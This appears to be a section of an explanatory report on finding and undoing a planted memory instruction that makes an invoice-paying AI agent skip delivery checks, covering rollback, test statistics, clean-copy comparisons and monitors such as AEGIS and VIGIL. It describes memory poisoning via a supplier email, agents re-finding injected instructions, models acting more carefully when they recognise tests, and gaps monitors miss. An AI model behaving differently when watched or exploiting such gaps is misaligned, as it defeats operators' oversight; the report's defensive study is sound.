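*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* recommends that agent memory have version history, expiry and rollback, as databases do, and notes that current defenses typically check an entry only when the agent writes it. Rollback is easy if the operator knows when the bad entry was added, but operators usually know only when they found it.

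Suppose an agent writes five notes every working day. Someone from finance reads all of its memory at the end of day 20, the supplier's email arrives on day 40, and the operator finds the exemption at the end of day 60.

| Remedy | Notes removed | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the exemption | 1 | Later notes and skills based on it |
| Restore the version from the end of day 39 | 105 | Anything planted earlier |
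| Restore the version read on day 20 | 200 | Anything the reader missed |
| Start with an empty memory | 300 | Nothing in memory, but the email still exists |

The operator can restore day 39 only if they can date the email. Searching old versions for the sentence may give a date that is too late, because the agent could have worded the exemption differently at first. A provenance record that leads back to the email is more reliable. Without one, the sensible choice is to restore the last version that a competent person read, which makes regular reading valuable even when the reader finds nothing. A weekly review limits the loss to a week's notes, provided the reader would have recognized the exemption. The company also has to keep old versions for longer than an intrusion is likely to go unnoticed. If it had kept only 14 days of backups, every one of them would contain the line.

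With a derivation graph, the operator could delete only the exemption and the notes that descend from it, but how many notes this saves depends on what the graph counts as a parent. MEMORY.md loads every morning, so the exemption was in the context for every note the agent wrote after day 40. If the graph counts everything in the context as a parent, nearly all 105 notes descend from the exemption and the operator keeps almost none of them. If it counts only text that strongly influenced a note, the operator keeps more notes but may also keep a disguised copy of the exemption.

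The operator can restore removed notes after someone checks them against other records. A judgment about which discrepancies matter takes much longer to check than a supplier's numbering format, so the agent will probably lose the notes that took it longest to learn.

The operator also has to remove the source of the attacker's instruction before restarting the agent. Leong tested a defense that left memories in place but took away the tool for reading them. It reduced the attack's success rate to zero for eight of nine open-weight models. But in a further test on Amazon's Bedrock service, models from three developers found the instruction again in the company documents it had come from, and the attack succeeded in 32.5–97.5% of runs. If the supplier's email is still in the inbox, a restored invoice agent can read it and write the same note again. The agent can also recreate the note from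 saved transcripts or from its records of invoices paid after a single check.

Restoring memory doesn't undo payments. If the log shows which notes were loaded in each session, the operator can list that supplier's invoices from day 40 onward and compare each one with its delivery record by hand.

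## Verifying by behavior: tests and monitoring of actions

An operator can compare payments with delivery records to find out whether the invoice agent skipped the second check. This doesn't require opening MEMORY.md, and it works the same way wherever the exemption is, even if no file contains it.

The operator can test the agent on sample invoices before it starts work, or monitor its actions while it works. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly separates fixed tests from monitoring. Testing can expose the exemption before any money leaves the company, but only if one of the tests triggers it. Monitoring covers every real invoice, but the payment may have gone out by the time it raises an alarm.

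### How many tests it takes

If a planted instruction changes the agent's behavior on a fraction p of inputs, n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, just as n random checks can all miss a provider's altered replies. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the tester needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p.

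| Share of inputs affected | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If the exempt supplier sends one invoice in a thousand, the operator needs at least 2,995 tests, and probably many more, because a test reveals the exemption only when the skipped check would have changed the decision. If one invoice in 50 lacks a matching delivery record, then only one ordinary invoice in 50,000 comes from this supplier and should have failed, so the operator needs about 150,000 tests. The operator can avoid most of these tests by using only test invoices that lack a delivery record, or by checking whether the agent looked up the record instead of whether it approved the payment.

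The agent may also ignore the planted line some of the time. In the *MemHarmBench* experiments, agents followed a retained rule in 59–76% of later tasks. If the agent follows the line 60% of the time, the number of tests needed rises from 2,995 to about 5,000.

Random testing is wasteful when the operator can guess what the exemption depends on. A company with 1,000 suppliers could send four faulty invoices in each supplier's name, for a total of 4,000 tests. A rule that the agent follows 60% of the time would then have a 2.6% chance (0.4^4) of going undetected. But the exemption might apply only to small invoices, or only in December. Testing each supplier across five invoice size ranges and twelve months would increase the 1,000 cases to 60,000.

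### Why small changes disappear in the noise

An agent can do well at a task in one run and fail it in the next. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, resets the software to the same state before every run. One model still scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Depending on the setup, the share of tasks an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Even with the temperature set to zero, which turns off random choice, one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and each small difference then changed what the model read next.

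*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that detecting a 2-point change takes about 9 runs and a 1-point change about 36. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change. An exemption for one supplier in a thousand moves the agent's overall score by at most 0.1 points, so an operator who tracks only average accuracy would need around 3,600 runs of all 500 tasks to detect it.

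Individual changed outcomes can mislead too, as the even split between better and worse code in the Bochum study showed.

### Comparing the agent with a clean copy

A paired comparison removes much of the noise, because both versions of the agent get the same tasks and the operator compares them case by case. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. The operator sets up two copies of the agent. One loads the current files. The other loads the approved system prompt, AGENTS.md and skill, with a MEMORY.md that is empty or that a competent person has read.
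2. Both copies get the same invoices, the same date and the same tool results. Neither can make a real payment.
3. Each copy handles every invoice several times. The operator resets its memory after each run, so that the tests don't change its notes.
4. The operator compares the two copies supplier by supplier.

Suppose each copy handles one faulty invoice ten times. With the current files, the agent approves it seven times, and with the clean files, never. If the files made no difference, the seven approvals could have fallen anywhere among the 20 runs. The chance that all seven would land in the ten runs with the current files is

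C(10,7) / C(20,7) = 120 / 77,520, or about 1 in 650

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. That is strong evidence for one supplier. If the counts were three and one instead, a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would happen by chance 29% of the time, and the operator would need more runs. Someone who compares a thousand suppliers should also retest any that stand out, since a thousand comparisons give luck a thousand chances.

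Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built a paired test for a related problem, changes in a model's behavior after further training. Kaplan first compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, where the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. Kaplan also makes changes of known strength to find the smallest shift the test can detect. The operator of the invoice agent could do the same by comparing the clean copy with itself, and by planting an exemption for an invented supplier in a third copy to see whether the test finds it.

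Kaplan's test could reliably detect shifts of about 3 to 11 points on its two main sets of questions, depending on the model and its settings. Each set had 30 questions in six wordings. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions. Telling a misbehavior rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent replies from each version. In a preliminary run, two of seven kinds of conduct shifted but the average over all seven didn't, which is a good reason to compare by supplier.

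In Kaplan's most surprising result, a small model that reasoned before answering was indistinguishable from one trained on correct medical advice, even though three-quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave acceptable answers to questions about self-interest 30 percentage points less often. The training changed the model's weights, so the result is most relevant to compromise of the model itself. Testers should use the same reasoning setting as the working agent, and a company that might later switch reasoning off to save money should test that setting too.

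The two copies may behave differently for a legitimate reason, because the current notes contain information the clean copy lacks, such as which suppliers number their invoices oddly. To find the note responsible, the operator can remove half the notes, repeat the test, and keep halving whichever part still produces the difference. With 300 notes, this takes about nine rounds if a single note is the cause.

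A match is only as reliable as the clean copy. If the approved AGENTS.md already contained the exemption, both copies will approve the invoice. The same happens if an altered harness adds the line to both, so the clean copy should run on a fresh installation on another machine. If someone altered the model itself, both copies share the fault, and the comparison can reveal it only if the clean copy uses a model from another source.

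An overseer without access to the agent's files can't build a clean copy, but can compare the agent's answers from two dates. *You've Changed* (2025) does this for models behind an online service, using a statistical test of whether two batches of text came from the same source. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) includes altered system prompts among the changes such a service can undergo. For the invoice agent, however, a detected change could come from a month of ordinary notes, and general questions would rarely involve the exempt supplier.

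### When the agent can tell it is being tested

This arithmetic assumes that the agent treats a test like ordinary work. If the exemption applies only outside tests, p is zero in every test and (1 − 0)^n equals 1 for any n, so running more tests adds no evidence. An attacker could write such a condition into the planted line, or the model might behave more carefully on its own when a task looks artificial.

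Current models can often recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied represented test prompts and real prompts differently in their internal states.

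Those results measure an ability. Whether models act on it is less settled, and the evidence points in more than one direction:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a task that tempted it to cheat. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the top said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The post calls its findings very tentative.
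- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, upward if the stated purpose was right and downward if it was wrong.
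- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The post objects that Anthropic doesn't report which way those choices went, or by how much.

So a test can make an agent look either better or worse than it is. For a planted exemption, the worrying case is the one peralice found, where the agent behaves better because it is being tested. One cheating task and one pair of models are too few to show how common this is, but models are getting better at recognizing tests, so it is unwise to put much weight on an obviously artificial one.

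Testers can make their tests look more like real work. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses questions that resemble ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider can't spot them and send them to the genuine model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reuse real conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They keep the beginning of a past ChatGPT conversation and have a new model write the next reply. In these tests, models showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as often as they did in real use.

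The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some misbehavior later changed by at least half, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But one kind of misbehavior was 21 times as common as the replays had forecast. Williams and colleagues found it hard to simulate tools that depend on outside records. The invoice agent relies on such tools, and if it sends the delivery system a query that it didn't send in the original run, there is no recorded answer to return.

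The operator could instead slip faulty invoices in real suppliers' names into the morning's batch and have the bank hold any resulting payment. The agent would then run with its real files, tools and date, leaving few differences from normal work that a planted condition could depend on. This is slow, since covering 1,000 suppliers once takes 200 working days at five invoices a day. Someone also has to remove any notes the agent writes about the fake invoices.

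### AEGIS: checking actions against the agent's task

Monitoring avoids the problem of an agent recognizing a test because it observes the agent's real work. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe AEGIS, a monitor for agents on supercomputers that many research groups share, in *Attestation is All You Need*. They call their approach behavioral attestation. Ordinary remote attestation reports what a machine loaded, whereas AEGIS reports what the agent did and whether its task allowed it.

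AEGIS defends against text-level compromise, in which planted text turns an agent with a legitimate user's full access against that user. The attacker can leave this text in shared files, a shared temporary folder or the output of a compromised tool. AEGIS assumes that the attacker doesn't control the operating system's kernel, the job scheduler, the monitoring programs or the model's provider.

Before the agent starts, AEGIS gives it a signed profile of which files it may read, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may send. A person can write the profile, adapt a template, or have a language model draft it from the task description. While the agent runs, a program in the kernel records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file, connect to a network or start another program. Once a second, AEGIS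 signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also checks for one agent leaving data where another picks it up. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts off its file access, suspends it or shuts it down.

The researchers built four attacks, each of which stole data by a different route. On a real machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, about half a second after it began. By then, the agent had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. In a separate controlled experiment, they switched off parts of the verifier:

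| Switched off | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 4 |
| Known attack patterns (signatures) | 3 of 4 |
| Limits on data volume | 3 of 4 |
| Checks on sensitive files | 3 of 4 |
| Comparison between agents | 3 of 4 |
| All of these, leaving only rules about file locations | 0 of 4 |

Li, Niu and colleagues report that behavioral limits alone caught 75% of attacks (three of four), and that adding signatures raised this to 100% (all four). Each check caught exactly one attack that the others missed, so the test suite shows that every check works as intended, but it provides little evidence about attacks nobody had in mind when designing the checks. Even if the four were a random sample of all attacks, a monitor that detects only 47% of attacks would catch all four about 5% of the time.

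AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. By the same arithmetic as for tests, its true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 7%, far too high for an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day.

### Harm that stays within the permitted actions

AEGIS would not catch the supplier exemption. To pay the exempt supplier, the invoice agent opens the invoice, reads the purchase order and contacts the payment system, all of which its task requires. The violation is a skipped lookup, and a list of permitted actions doesn't require the agent to perform any of them. Li, Niu and colleagues acknowledge the general limit that actions in a gap in the profile don't count as violations.

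System calls also give too little detail, so a monitor needs access to the agent's tool calls. System calls show that the agent connected to the company's accounting system, but if the connection is encrypted, they don't show whether the agent requested a purchase order or a delivery record.

*VIGIL* (2026) works at that level, checking an agent's sequence of tool calls against rules taken from the documentation of its skills. Some of these rules permit an action only after a specified earlier step. A rule requiring a successful delivery check before payment would stop the exempted payments, as the same rule in an attested guardrail would. But if the attacker put the exemption in the skill's documentation before anyone derived the rules, the rules could include it.

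A company can have a second model read the agent's record and judge whether it followed policy, but that model may miss violations that a simple program would catch. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested model judges on 2,160 simulated customer-service sessions. In 11 of them, the agent made a forbidden database change. The judge approved 10 or 11 of these 11 sessions, even when given the policy, and a stronger judge approved 6. A simple program that compared the actual changes with the expected ones caught all 11. The first judge gave the same verdict on repeated readings 98.2% of the time, so its consistency did not indicate accuracy.

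Eleven cases are few, and the program had the correct answer for whether a change should occur. The invoice agent's operator has the same advantage for this one rule. A nightly program can use the bank's statement and the warehouse's own data to list every payment without a matching delivery record. It would expose the exemption at any of the four levels of compromise, as long as the attacker can't alter those records, and it needs no estimate of p. If the company handles 100 invoices a day and one in a thousand comes from the exempt supplier, the first such invoice arrives after about ten days on average. The program flags the first one that was paid without a delivery record.

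This works because someone had already written down what should happen. But a planted line that told the agent to answer one supplier's questions last, or to describe a rival's invoices as riskier, would break no rule that a program could check. The operator could compare response times or approval rates between suppliers, but these can also differ for legitimate reasons, so the operator would need the paired comparison to isolate the effect of the notes.

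### Changed text and changed behavior

Hashes and behavior fail in different cases, so neither can replace the other.

| Case | Comparing hashes | Watching behavior |
|---|---|---|
| New exemption in AGENTS.md, no invoice from that supplier yet | Finds the change | Nothing to see |
| Exemption that the agent ignores | Finds the change | Nothing to see |
| Exemption already in the approved baseline | No difference | Payments without delivery records |
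| Altered model on the provider's servers | No difference | Payments without delivery records |
| Corrected spelling in AGENTS.md | Raises an alarm | No effect |
| Honest mistake by an untampered agent | No difference | A payment without a delivery record |

A hash comparison can find a dormant instruction on the day it appears, however rarely it applies. This is a large advantage over testing, which takes more effort when the conditions that trigger an instruction are rare. But testing and monitoring behavior reveals effects that come from approved text or from the model, where there is no changed file to find.

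The last row is why a bad payment shouldn't end the inquiry. Agents make mistakes without any attacker, so one unchecked payment doesn't establish that anybody planted anything. The operator can rerun that invoice with the current files and with the clean copy. If only the current files lead to approval, the cause is probably in their text. If both copies lead to approval, the clean copy may contain the same planted line, the model may be altered, or the agent may be bad at this kind of invoice. In that case, the operator should require a person's approval for such payments until someone finds the cause.
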